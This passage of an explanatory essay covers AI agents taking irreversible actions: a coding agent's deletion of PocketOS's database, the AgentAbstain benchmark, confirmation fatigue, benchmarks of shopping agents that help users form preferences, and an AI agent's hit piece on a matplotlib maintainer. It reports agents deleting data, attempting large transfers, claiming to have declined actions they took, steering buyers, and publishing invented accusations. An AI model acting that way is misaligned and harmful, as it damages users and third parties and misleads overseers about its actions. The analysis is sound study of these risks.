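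PocketOS faced a version of this problem. Since the deletion, the rental companies that used it had been working from the three-month-old copy and rebuilding their bookings by hand. Anyone restoring Friday's database over that copy would have had to avoid overwriting what the companies had entered over the weekend.

Whether an undo works can depend on small details of a system. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the tab without saving, and then reopened it with the browser's command for restoring closed tabs. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in an editor that allows bold type and headings was lost in all three. Whether an agent can close a tab without losing unsaved text therefore depends on the browser and the page.

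Restoring a backup can't undo a disclosure. If an agent sends a customer list to the wrong person, the company still has the list, and deleting the message doesn't make the recipient forget it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put intended delivery of information to outsiders in R4, even when the sender can delete the message. They don't let any later rule lower that class while the action remains a disclosure.

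Their classes are sensible terms, but there is little evidence for the labels they gave particular tools. They describe the labels on their 536 tools as drafts prepared with help from AI. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools. His ratings matched the draft label for 75 of them and were higher, meaning harder to reverse, for 67, which suggests that the right class for an action is often open to dispute. No independent raters took part. The recovery tests used a few deliberately chosen cases, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often.

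### Whether agents hold back when they should

The PocketOS loss is a single incident. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, using 263 pairs of almost identical tasks in simulated workplaces with working tools. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The researchers made one change to the other, such as removing a detail from the instructions or making two records contradict each other, so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

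An agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that chose at random would score at most 25% on average.

The average score across 17 models was 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the ordinary tasks correctly, but only 59.1% of the tasks in which they should have stopped. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the second kind of task.

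One of the eight types of problem involved high-stakes actions. Scores there ranged from 6.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 53.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Opus 4.7 at 48.1%. These scores are low partly because models failed the ordinary version of some tasks, which has nothing to do with caution. Among the high-stakes pairs where each model completed the ordinary version, Opus 4.7 held back on the other version 77.5% of the time, compared with 10% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each type had only 30 to 39 pairs and each model attempted each task once, so small gaps between models mean little, but the gap between these two is hard to attribute to chance.

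About half of the pairs asked the agent to change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest asked only for a report. Liu and colleagues found that the models showed no more restraint when asked to make a change, although one would hope for more where a mistake would have effects beyond a faulty report. The models held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that called for a change and in 61.8% of those that called for a report.

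Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted one another. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have stopped, it took the action and then told the user that it had declined. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have the money.

In the tasks where the problem came to light during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already shown the agent the warning sign. In most of these failures, then, the agent had the relevant facts and carried on. This differs from the weakness found in Tang and colleagues' planning tests, where models often didn't ask about the facts that mattered.

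Language models don't always behave this way. In the apartment problems of Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 made most of their errors by stepping in needlessly. In those problems, though, the models only had to choose between asking and acting. An agent with a job to finish and the tools to finish it is in a situation more like the one at PocketOS, so *AgentAbstain* is the better guide to its behavior.

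The test gives a flat refusal the same credit as a well-chosen question, so a good score doesn't show that an agent would ask its user a useful question. Another limitation is that AI models generated the tasks and judged the agents' final replies. Three human reviewers checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated at least 94 as well designed.

Better prompting can make agents more accurate about when to ask. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report separately, at each step, how unsure they were about what the user wanted and how confident they were in their next action. When doubt about the request rose above a set level, the agent asked the user. Half of the test tasks lacked important details. In simulated household tasks, these agents scored 73% higher than agents that reported a single confidence figure. The score combined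 the share of an agent's questions that were necessary with the share of necessary questions it asked.

This method would probably not have saved Crane's database. His request seems clear from his description, and the danger came from a step he had not asked for and had no reason to expect. An agent that asks only when it is unsure about the request will not ask before taking a drastic step to carry out a request it understands. For deletions, an agent needs to ask whenever the possible loss is large, even if the request is clear.

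### What an automatic yes is worth

The obvious remedy is to make the agent request confirmation before anything destructive. This works only if somebody reads the request.

Suppose that 2 in every 100 deletions an agent proposes are mistakes. One user reads each request, approves all the sound ones and catches nine mistakes out of ten. The chance that a deletion she approves is a mistake is about 0.2%. Another user approves every request without reading it, so his approval is no evidence that a deletion is sound, and the chance stays at 2%. If he reads one request in five as carefully as she does and approves the rest unread, the chance falls only to about 1.6%.

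His approval may even make matters worse. An agent that would otherwise have checked a backup or chosen a milder fix may go ahead without doing either because he said yes. There is also now a record that he agreed, which may weaken any complaint he makes later.

Frequent requests tempt users to approve without reading. Waghmare and Sufi used recordings of 1,209 harmless runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to count how often an agent following their rules would have paused for approval. It would have paused 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause. Because all the runs were harmless, a user who approved every request would have come to no harm and would have learned that reading them was unnecessary.

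A rule that paused only for the most serious actions would have cut the number of requests for approval to 1,087. But Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 runs in which an attacker had tricked the agent into doing something harmful, and that rule would have caught only 9 of them. Their full set of rules would have caught all 29, although 11 of those depended on treating ordinary visits to web pages as a possible way for information to leak out.

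These figures count interruptions but don't show how people respond to them, because no user was there to answer. The review of the paper's own labels gives one small example of how people handle approvals. Sufi rated 148 tools, and for 139 of them he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed. One of the AI's suggestions had classed a browser tool as having no effect, though it could write a file. The paper acknowledges that approving in batches limits how independent the ratings are. Someone tidying a folder at the end of a working day has much less reason to be careful than a researcher checking data for publication.

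Some users may not see an agent's requests for confirmation. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's report claimed that many newer programmers set their agents to confirm everything automatically. One anonymous comment is not reliable evidence of how common this is, but with such a setting, an agent can complete a confirmation procedure without a person taking part.

### Delays, permissions and refusals

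Several proposals made after the PocketOS deletion require more than a simple yes. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. This would have stopped the PocketOS agent, which could have typed "DELETE" into a box without help. The owner might also pay more attention to a code than to a button, because codes would be rarer and take more effort, but this is a guess that would need testing.

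Prisma, which makes database software, has moved away from confirmation prompts. One of its tools used to offer to reset a database and warn that all data would be lost, which left the user, in Prisma's words, "One `y` away from disaster". Later versions stopped offering the reset, and then began to block the most destructive commands from any agent they detected until a person explicitly consented. Prisma now argues that software should make the catastrophic action impossible to start, rather than just give a better warning. It is using that argument to sell a new product, but the history of its own prompt supports the argument.

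Narrower permissions can force an agent to ask first. If Crane's token had allowed only changes to web domains, Railway would have rejected the deletion, and the agent would have had to find another fix or go back to him. Crane complains that Railway offered no such limits. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens restricted to a single project, or to one environment within it, but concedes that its website didn't make the right choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production database. But Crane had made his token to manage web domains, and if those belonged to the production system, a token restricted to production might have allowed the deletion too. Crane also asked for limits on the type of action, which would have blocked the deletion in either case.

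Railway's main change was the 48-hour delay. It works as long as someone notices the loss within two days, even if the agent fails to recognise a dangerous command or a busy user doesn't read a request. Crane was appealing to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of losing the data, so with the delay in place he could have reversed the deletion himself that afternoon. The translator, who didn't notice her file was missing for fourteen months, would have needed a much longer delay.

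## Buying something unfamiliar: questions about preferences not yet formed

Crane knew that he wanted to keep his database, and the translator knew which files she wanted deleted, though she was wrong about what she would need. Someone buying an unfamiliar product may not have formed a preference yet. If an assistant asks a first-time hiker how deep the tread on her boots should be, she can't find the answer by thinking harder, because she has never had a reason to prefer one tread depth to another.

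Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin argue in *Beyond expert users* (2026) that most AI agents treat their users as experts who know what they want and only have to be asked. In their example, a buyer asks for hiking boots and gives her size, budget and preferred colour. She doesn't mention width, because she doesn't know that boots can run narrow or wide. She also doesn't mention the depth of the lugs, the raised blocks on the sole, though it affects where she can safely walk. An agent could match every detail she gave and still recommend the wrong boots. Even if it listed the right pair, she might not recognise it.

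### What a buyer needs before she can answer

Saracay and colleagues sort a product's features by what a buyer needs before she can form a preference about them.

| Kind of feature | What the buyer needs | An example with boots |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Her size or budget |
| Experience | Real options to look at and compare | Whether she likes a high ankle |
| Credence | An explanation of something she doesn't know | How deep the lugs should be |

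The same feature can belong in different rows for different people. A mountain guide, for example, could state her preferred lug depth as easily as her shoe size.

The terms "experience quality" and "credence quality" come from economics. Economists usually call something an experience quality when buyers learn about it by using the product, and a credence quality when buyers can't easily judge it even then. Whether a boot rubs after ten miles is an experience quality in this sense, because a buyer can't tell from a picture. Saracay and colleagues instead use the terms for what a buyer can learn in conversation, before she pays.

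CoPref models a buyer who, at each point in the conversation, has preferences about some features and none about the rest. She can form a preference about a search feature when the agent asks about it. For an experience feature, she needs the agent to show her a product and describe that feature of it, and for a credence feature, she needs a technical explanation. If the agent only asks about lug depth, she replies that she doesn't know yet.

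Many earlier tests simulated users who could answer every question. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users who had fixed preferences and answered truthfully. One wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini learned that the user avoided spicy food with its third question, about dietary restrictions. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked about regional dishes and festivals first and learned it with its fifth. Success rates ranged from 32% to 98% depending on the task, with models that are now well out of date. Better questions could always have helped these users, because their preferences already existed.

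### Twenty-five people and a sweater

To see whether real people resemble CoPref's buyer, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater through an AI agent. Each person went through ten features, including price, neckline, material and shoulder style. They could answer in their own words, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for examples or an explanation. Anyone who asked for help received it and was then asked the question again.

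Every participant needed help with at least one of the ten features. Examples alone or explanations alone were enough for 56% of participants, while the other 44% asked for both. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases where they asked for examples and 75% of cases where they asked for an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of features that need explaining. Most people have bought a sweater before and would probably need more help with hiking boots or a hearing aid.

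The participants were mostly young, and the researchers recruited them by word of mouth. A more serious limitation is that the study counted any typed answer as a preference. Participants who asked for help, read it and then saw the same question again may have felt obliged to type something. No comparison group faced the question twice without help in between, so it is unclear how much the examples contributed. People who answered at once may not have had settled preferences either. A participant who typed "wool" without knowing how wool differs from acrylic would have counted as someone who knew what they wanted.

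The 85% measures how often people gave an answer after seeing examples, while q, the answer accuracy in the walnut-tree calculation, measures how often an answer matches what the person later wishes. The study can't be used to estimate q, because nobody in it bought a sweater or wore one for a winter. If 85 of 100 people ask for a high collar after looking at examples, q could still be 0.9 or 0.5.

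### How agents did with simulated shoppers

The same researchers built CoShop, a benchmark in which agents help CoPref shoppers choose clothes, films or books. Each domain has 100 simulated shoppers, each modelled on a real person's records from H&M, MovieLens or Goodreads. The right answer, or target, is the last item the real person bought or rated at least four stars out of five.

The person's past purchases determine which features the simulated shopper can talk about. Suppose the target is a wool sweater, and a tenth of the catalogue is wool. If wool made up more than twice that share of the person's purchases (over 20%), the shopper can say that she wants wool when the agent asks. If it made up between 5% and 20%, she has to see examples first. If it made up less than half the catalogue's share (under 5%), she needs an explanation. On average, a clothes shopper starts with preferences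 about 4 of the roughly 37 features that apply to her target.

The agent can talk to the shopper for up to five turns. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and she picks one. A language model writes her replies and makes her choice, using only the preferences she has formed by that point. The attempt succeeds if she picks the target.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to help her form them. The highest score any of the five models reached in any domain was 56%, by GPT-5.2 for clothes, while the best score for books was 20%. Developers have released stronger models since, so a comparison within one model is more informative than the scores. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with shoppers who could answer a question about any feature, but 27.7% of the time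 when some features required examples or explanations.

The models asked many questions, but often not useful ones. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something the shopper had already said. For instance, it asked a shopper who wanted a film about survival whether a survival plot was a firm requirement. All the models showed example products, but often described only the features the shopper had already mentioned, so she learned nothing new about what she might want.

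None of the models offered a technical explanation unprompted, so no shopper formed a preference about a credence feature. This failure is less serious than it looks, because an explanation counted only if it ran to at least a paragraph on a single feature. "Deeper lugs grip mud better" would not have counted, though it may be all a first-time hiker needs. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Because they come from reading records, they mark all 100 book shoppers as needing an explanation before they could have a preference about the author, which is not how most people choose novels.

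The gain from better examples doesn't depend on that rule. Saracay and colleagues replaced the agents' descriptions of example products with complete ones that listed every feature in the catalogue. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, the simulated shoppers formed 61% of their preferences by the end of the conversation, up from 44%, and the success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Giving agents the shopper's past purchases did not help. A real shopper, unlike a simulated one, might get bored and stop reading a description that long, so in practice an agent should probably mention one or two features she hasn't thought about.

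CoShop also shows a weakness in confirmation requests. GPT-5.2 included the right garment in its five recommendations for 65% of the clothes shoppers, but only 56% of them chose it. Shoppers who were given complete descriptions and a full set of preferences picked the target more often than the agents had ranked it first. A yes-or-no request before payment therefore protects a buyer only if she has learned what to look for. If she doesn't know that width matters, she will approve narrow boots as readily as wide ones.

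### Preferences that appear or change in conversation

People writing or drawing with an assistant have the same difficulty. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who wants a personal essay with "a unique tone" but can't say which tone. One draft is too emotional and the next too distant. She realises only after several attempts that she wants to reveal something personal while keeping her emotions in check.

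To train models for such users, Kim and colleagues simulated people whose wishes run from the general to the specific. A user may know that she wants a poem about a pet but not yet that she wants a cat. She can't answer if the model asks what type of pet, but if it shows her a poem about a cat or asks whether she would like one, she recognises the idea and adopts it. In this simulation, a question can help form a preference as long as it names an option. CoPref is stricter. It may be too strict, because a question such as "Would you like wool, or cotton, which is less likely to itch?" already contains a short explanation.

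Instructing models to help users discover their wishes had mixed results. Llama-3.1-8B mainly asked questions the simulated users couldn't answer, and its score for wishes discovered in drawing tasks fell from 45.6 to 40.0. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options instead, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0. The researchers then trained both models with a reward for each newly discovered wish and a penalty for long replies. In most tasks, the best trained version beat the best untrained alternative, typically by about 10%.

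They also had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary version and 72% for the one with special instructions. If the groups were equal in size, the trained and ordinary versions differed by one person.

*ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on shopping and travel booking, and includes both preferences that change and new ones that appear. A traveller may want a business-class upgrade for under $150, learn that none exists, and settle for one under $200. A runner may not know that some shoes contain carbon-fibre plates until the agent mentions a pair that does, and then decide she wants plates too. *ACCORD* calls the runner's new wish a triggered preference. The simulated user doesn't reveal it until the agent mentions that feature, however many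 general questions the agent asks.

In the shopping tasks, the five models scored between 0.71 and 0.80 out of 1 on firm preferences that the user already had but hadn't mentioned. They scored between 0.09 and 0.23 on triggered preferences, though the 100 scenarios included only about 35 of these. *ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind for every model in both domains, but in the travel tasks DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on wishes that no available option could meet. A likely reason is that each travel booking had only about 14 options, compared with more than a million products in the shop, so an agent comparing flights was more likely to mention the detail that mattered. The agent could also satisfy a triggered preference by luck, because the score depended on the booking and not on whether the traveller ever voiced the wish.

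The agents did not consistently improve when they were also told to state, at each step, whether anything about the user's wishes was uncertain. Matsnev's agents had done better with a similar method, but there the requests lacked important details and the agent could notice the gap. With a triggered preference, neither the agent nor the user has any reason to suspect that something is missing.

In both shopping tests, a purchase is the only good outcome. A CoShop shopper has to pick one of the five recommendations, and an agent in *ACCORD* that buys nothing scores zero. Neither test gives an agent credit for telling the user that she doesn't know enough to buy yet, which may be the best advice when she can't return the product.

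### When the buyer can't send it back

A hiker who buys the wrong boots can usually return them if she has worn them only indoors, and she will learn more about width from ten minutes on the stairs than from any explanation. Most shopping mistakes can be corrected afterwards in this way, so an agent that forgets to mention width causes only an inconvenience.

A stone worktop is different because the supplier cuts it to fit one kitchen and is unlikely to take it back. If a couple ask an agent to help them choose one, the agent can ask for their measurements and budget. It can send them to look at slabs, where they may discover that they dislike heavy veining, and explain that lemon juice leaves dull marks on marble but not on most granite. Each step lets the couple object before the supplier cuts the stone, when changing their minds costs them nothing. Examples and explanations therefore replace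 later correction better than bare questions do, because they give people something specific to react to, as the draft letter did for the tenant.

But a visit to a showroom doesn't tell the couple what it is like to live with marble. Once they know that it marks, they may sincerely say they don't mind, but they are predicting how they will feel in the third year, when it has rings all over it. They would learn more by cutting lemons on a spare piece of marble for a month before they commit. Leaving the walnut tree for another summer serves the same purpose.

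CoShop can't measure this gap, because any preference a simulated shopper forms fits her target and never changes. In the walnut-tree calculation, her answer accuracy would be exactly 1. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be less stable and that this simplification makes their shoppers easier to help. This strengthens their case that current agents do badly, but it also means that an agent with a perfect score might still leave real buyers disappointed a year later.

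The target is open to a similar doubt. For clothes, it is the last thing the person bought, whether or not they liked it, so a coat they wore once and gave away would still be the right answer. Someone new to a product may have no target at all. Several worktops might suit the couple equally well, or the one they come to want might depend on which slab they see first.

There is a little evidence on whether newly formed preferences last. Kim and colleagues found a genuine change of mind in only four of their 75 conversations with real people. In one, a writer asked for fantasy and later wanted the story grounded in reality. However, the task took about 15 minutes on average, and the researchers did not ask the writers again on another day, so preferences that held during the task may not last as long as a purchase such as a worktop.

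Older research in psychology gives some reason for doubt. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate. What people say they prefer also depends on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The couple might choose marble when the agent asks which stone is more beautiful, and granite when it asks which they would rather clean. Both answers would be sincere, and the agent would have to decide which to act on.

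Kanwal and Tran also describe evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected one less. This happens most when their original preferences were weak or uncertain, as they would be for an unfamiliar purchase. The couple may therefore grow fond of whichever stone they pick, as the homeowner might come to love either the light or the shade.

### When helping becomes steering

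An agent that can help people form preferences can also steer them. If the couple have no view about veining until the agent shows them three slabs, its choice of slabs partly decides what they will want. It can also push them towards granite without saying anything false, by telling them that marble marks easily but not that granite may need sealing.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that AI systems might gradually move people's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing only to serve their wishes. This is an argument about what could happen, not an experimental result. For example, a seller's agent could explain at length the features on which the most expensive stone does best.

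The experiments with simulated users can't detect such steering, because those users can only discover preferences that the researchers gave them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over people who start with no direction. In their training, a model gains nothing by planting a preference that the simulated user was not already disposed to adopt. A shop that trained an agent on real sales would have no such check, because any preference that ended in a purchase would look like a success, even if the agent had planted it.

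One reply to the objection is that no assistant can avoid influencing a buyer. Kanwal and Tran argue that asking about preferences also shapes them, so designers should govern this influence instead of pretending it is absent. An agent that only asked questions would leave the hiker to choose by price and colour, the features she already knows about. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks clarifying questions are neutral, but it doesn't show that any particular agent's influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran want preferences to develop in ways that people would endorse on reflection and that rest on accurate beliefs, but a couple in a showroom would struggle to tell whether an agent had met that standard.

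Another reply is to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots, defines manipulation as exploiting how people think or feel to steer them, mainly for the benefit of the system or its designer and not in the person's own considered interests. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that people can benefit from changing their views for good reasons. It suggests checking whether an assistant repeatedly hides alternatives, exploits concerns the user revealed earlier, or works towards a goal it has not disclosed. By these tests, the agent can legitimately tell the couple about lemon juice. It would be manipulating them if they mentioned being embarrassed by their kitchen when friends visit and it brought this up while showing them the most expensive stone.

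These tests are useful against a dishonest agent, but they miss an honest one that shows three pale slabs because those came first in the catalogue. It has no hidden goal, yet the couple may end up with a pale worktop they would not have chosen from a wider range. They can't easily check for alternatives it left out, because they don't know what they haven't seen. An auditor with the full catalogue and the records of many customers could check for them.

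An agent can reduce accidental steering by showing options that differ widely and giving the drawbacks of each. Before making a final purchase, it could also wait a few days and ask again, with different examples in a different order. Suppose 60 of 100 buyers have a stable preference between marble and granite, and the other 40 choose whichever they see first. If the agent reverses the order the second time, the 60 will repeat their answer and the 40 will change theirs, so the agent will know who isn't ready to buy.

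The check is weaker if those 40 choose at random. About 20 of them will give the same answer twice, so only 60 of the 80 consistent buyers, or 75%, will have a stable preference. Asking a third time would raise that to about 86%. Even then, the agent would know only that the couple's preference stayed the same across different examples over a few days, not whether they will still like marble once they have lived with it.

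## Public statements: prompts to reconsider and delays before posting

Unlike the couple choosing a worktop, who couldn't say which stone they wanted, someone who has just read an insult usually knows they want to answer it. They may change their mind by morning, but if an assistant has already published the answer, it will be too late to hold it back.

### Why deleting a post doesn't undo it

A writer can usually delete a post within seconds. That stops new readers from finding that copy, but it doesn't affect people who have already read it, saved a picture of it or acted on it. If a café owner publicly accuses a supplier of selling spoiled fish, and a restaurant reads the post and cancels its order with the supplier, deleting the post won't restore the order. Waghmare and Sufi put intended disclosures in their hardest class of action for much the same reason.

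Corrections and apologies have the same limit. A correction reaches only some of the people who saw the original, and some of those won't believe it. The remaining harm depends on the audience. The café owner could make peace with one supplier over the phone, but she couldn't reach everyone who had read her post.

### "Yes, send it"

Suppose a museum curator learns at nine in the evening that her director has given her exhibition to a colleague. She tells an AI assistant with access to her email to write a resignation letter and send it to the trustees and all 140 staff. The letter calls the director a coward. The assistant shows her the draft and the list of recipients, and asks whether to send it. She reads every word and says yes.

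Her approval is careful and sincere, but by Thursday she wishes she had resigned in two polite lines, or complained to the trustees and stayed. The museum may let her withdraw her resignation, but 140 people will remember what she called the director.

Clarifying questions could still have brought out some facts. The assistant might have asked whether she would lose a bonus by leaving before March, or whether she knew that the staff list included the volunteers. She could have answered both questions or looked up the answers. The assistant might also have asked whether, on Thursday, she would still want the letter sent, but she would have had to predict that while angry, and her anger could have distorted the prediction just as it had shaped the letter.

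The assistant had also removed the delay of writing the letter. The curator might have taken an hour to write it herself, and she might have calmed down before she finished. The assistant produced it in seconds. It is hard to say how much this matters, because the Twitter and Facebook experiments on reconsidering a post studied people who used social media without an assistant to write for them.

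### What Twitter's prompt changed

The largest of these experiments ran on Twitter for six weeks in early 2021. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) wanted to interrupt people in a "hot state", a brief period of strong emotion. When someone pressed send on a reply that Twitter's software rated as offensive, Twitter showed them the text in a box and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could send it unchanged, edit it or delete it.

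The software randomly assigned 219,052 users, about half to a group that saw the prompt and half to a group that never did. Because assignment was random and the groups were large, any sizeable difference between them probably came from the prompt. Before the experiment, people rated replies that the software had judged toxic, and for 95% of those replies, most raters agreed.

Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals and judged 37 to be less offensive, 60 equally offensive and three more offensive. In 18 cases, the user had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. If those 100 were typical, users cancelled or softened about 17% of the prompted replies and posted the rest in a form at least as offensive as the original.

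Over the six weeks, people in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the average of 6.20 in the other group. The total number of replies didn't change significantly, so the prompt doesn't seem to have put people off replying.

The prompt also seems to have affected what people wrote later. In the prompted group, 4.3% fewer users wrote a second reply that qualified for the prompt, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth such reply. (The paper's discussion gives 20% for the fifth reply, but its counts of 9,450 and 8,232 users give 12.9%.) These users may have become more careful, or may have learned which words triggered the prompt.

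Users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt, and a smaller share each time after that. People who often wrote offensive replies reacted to their first prompt much as everyone else did, which suggests that the prompt can work even on them while it is new.

Katsaros and colleagues also looked for signs of regret. They expected prompted users to delete fewer tweets afterwards, since they would have posted fewer in haste, but users in both groups deleted about 18 each. This is weak evidence that the prompt failed to prevent regret, because people delete tweets for many reasons. Users cancelled fewer than 0.2 replies each at the prompt, on average. Even if they would otherwise have deleted all of those replies later, the effect would have been smaller than the standard error of 0.41, a measure of how much the two groups might differ by chance.

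Deletion is a poor measure of regret because someone who regrets a reply may leave it up if the other person has already seen it. The researchers didn't ask users a week or a month later which replies they regretted sending, or whether they regretted cancelling any. All three worked at the time for Twitter, which wanted less offensive content. But people don't always regret offensive replies, and the curator could regret a letter that contained no insult.

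### Countdowns and reminders on Facebook

Katsaros and colleagues summarise a 2011 study led by Yang Wang, which used interviews, diaries and surveys to find out what people regretted posting on Facebook. Negative or offensive comments were common among the regretted posts, and people often said they had been venting frustration or had posted in a highly emotional state.

People who regret a post often say they were angry when they wrote it. This supports the idea that passing moods lead to regret, though people looking back may blame a mood for something they meant. It doesn't show how often angry posts lead to regret, because studies of regretted posts include few of the angry posts whose writers are still pleased with them.

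*Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, by Wang, Leon and colleagues, tested three changes to Facebook meant to prevent posts that users would regret: a reminder of who would see a post, a delay before publication, and feedback on what the user had written. The trial lasted three weeks with 21 users, 13 of whom gave interviews afterwards. In a later six-week trial with 28 users, the audience reminders prevented some unintended disclosures with little inconvenience, while participants found the delay both useful and annoying.

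These trials had too few participants to give a reliable estimate of how many regrets a delay prevents, but they can show how users might react to one. The later trial recorded how participants used the new features, what they posted and what they thought of the changes. Participants' opinions of a countdown during the trial don't show what they would think, a year later, of the posts they published after it ended.

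A short countdown is probably best at catching slips. Someone who meant to share a family photograph with eleven relatives but posted it publicly may notice at once when a reminder shows how many people can see it. But the curator already knows who will get her letter, and her anger will outlast any countdown that people would tolerate on every post.

### Separating the question from the pause

Twitter's prompt combined a question, a brief delay and a second look at the user's own words. It also implied disapproval, because it appeared only on replies that the software rated as offensive. Katsaros and colleagues compared the prompt only with no prompt, so their results can't show which of these features caused the effect.

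An invented example shows why the timing of the question matters. Suppose 100 people, all as angry as the curator, ask their assistants to send a letter at night. Of these, 60 will later regret sending it and 40 will be glad they did. If the assistants immediately ask whether to go ahead, perhaps 97 say yes, including 57 of the 60 who will regret it, so the question prevents three mistakes. If the assistants instead hold the letters and ask the same question at breakfast, 45 of the 60 say no, which prevents 45 mistakes, but so do six of the 40 who would have been glad to send theirs.

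In this example, the pause alone raises answer accuracy from 43% at night to 79% in the morning, with the wording of the question unchanged.

But a delay would help less than these numbers suggest if the assistant didn't ask for confirmation at the end of it. If the letters went out at nine unless somebody cancelled them, a person who had calmed down would have to remember the letter and cancel it in time. Some would oversleep, and others might avoid thinking about it out of embarrassment. If the assistant needs a second yes, a forgotten letter stays unsent, and that mistake is easier to fix.

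To find out how real people behave, researchers would need to compare four groups: people who send at once, people who first answer a question, people who wait, and people who wait and then answer the question. They would also need to ask everyone months later whether they were glad about what they had sent or held back.

### The matplotlib incident

Prompts to reconsider and delays before posting protect the sender, but an attack on someone else may not harm the sender. In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Shambaugh gives his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

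The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change to matplotlib's code. Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires every contribution to involve a person who understands the code. The agent then looked into his past work and posted an article of about 1,100 words under its own name. In it, the agent accused him of prejudice against AI, claimed that he felt threatened by it, and presented invented details as fact.

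An anonymous person later admitted to running the agent. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes part of their statement, which describes a "social experiment" in whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to blog often about its work. When it reported a comment from another programmer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but a "not" is probably missing, since the line falls between two denials.

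An anonymous statement by someone with good reason to play down their part is hard to check. *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request*, a press report reposted on SoylentNews, raised the possibility that a person had written the attack article or prompted an AI tool to write it. Shambaugh later plotted the agent's activity and found that it had worked around the clock for 59 hours and published the article in the eighth hour. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but accepts that someone could have started it with instructions to hit back.

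The operator's instructions were loose enough to allow such an article. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reproduces the file that set the agent's personality. It instructed the agent not to stand down, to call things out, and to ask for help only once it was stuck. Whatever the operator intended, this amounted to approving public statements before they were written. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared.

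According to SoylentNews, the article was gone from the agent's blog, but a copy was still available in the record of changes to the site. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* says that the attack still exists online. Both reports could be right, since copies can survive after a page is taken down. Shambaugh's rebuttal also helps keep the accusations in circulation because it quotes the article at length. The agent published an apology too, but The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* notes that the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

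Shambaugh's rough impression is that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its article. This fits the general problem with corrections, that many readers see only the accusation. He also worries that an employer's AI system might find the article and classify him as prejudiced. The worry is reasonable, though he doesn't report that it has happened.

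This one case can't show how common such attacks are. In November 2026, Matias (2026), whose earlier research was on preventing harassment in online discussions, was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples.

### People nobody asks

A confirmation request might have stopped the attack if the operator had read the article and disliked it, but the operator might also have approved it. An operator who thought Shambaugh deserved the attack, and never changed their mind, would have an answer accuracy of 1. The walnut-tree calculation would then favor publishing, because it includes only the user's gains and losses.

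Someone could add Shambaugh's losses to the calculation, but the operator couldn't say how large they were. They depended on facts about Shambaugh's life, such as whether he was looking for a job, and nobody was going to ask him about those.

Consulting the person named would sometimes work very well. While covering the story, the news site Ars Technica published quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Shambaugh writes that the site hadn't contacted him. He would have known for certain whether he had written those sentences, so one message to him would have exposed the error before publication. Ars Technica later withdrew the article, though an archived copy survives, and issued a statement. Some readers wrongly took the withdrawal to mean that the attack on Shambaugh had never happened as reported.

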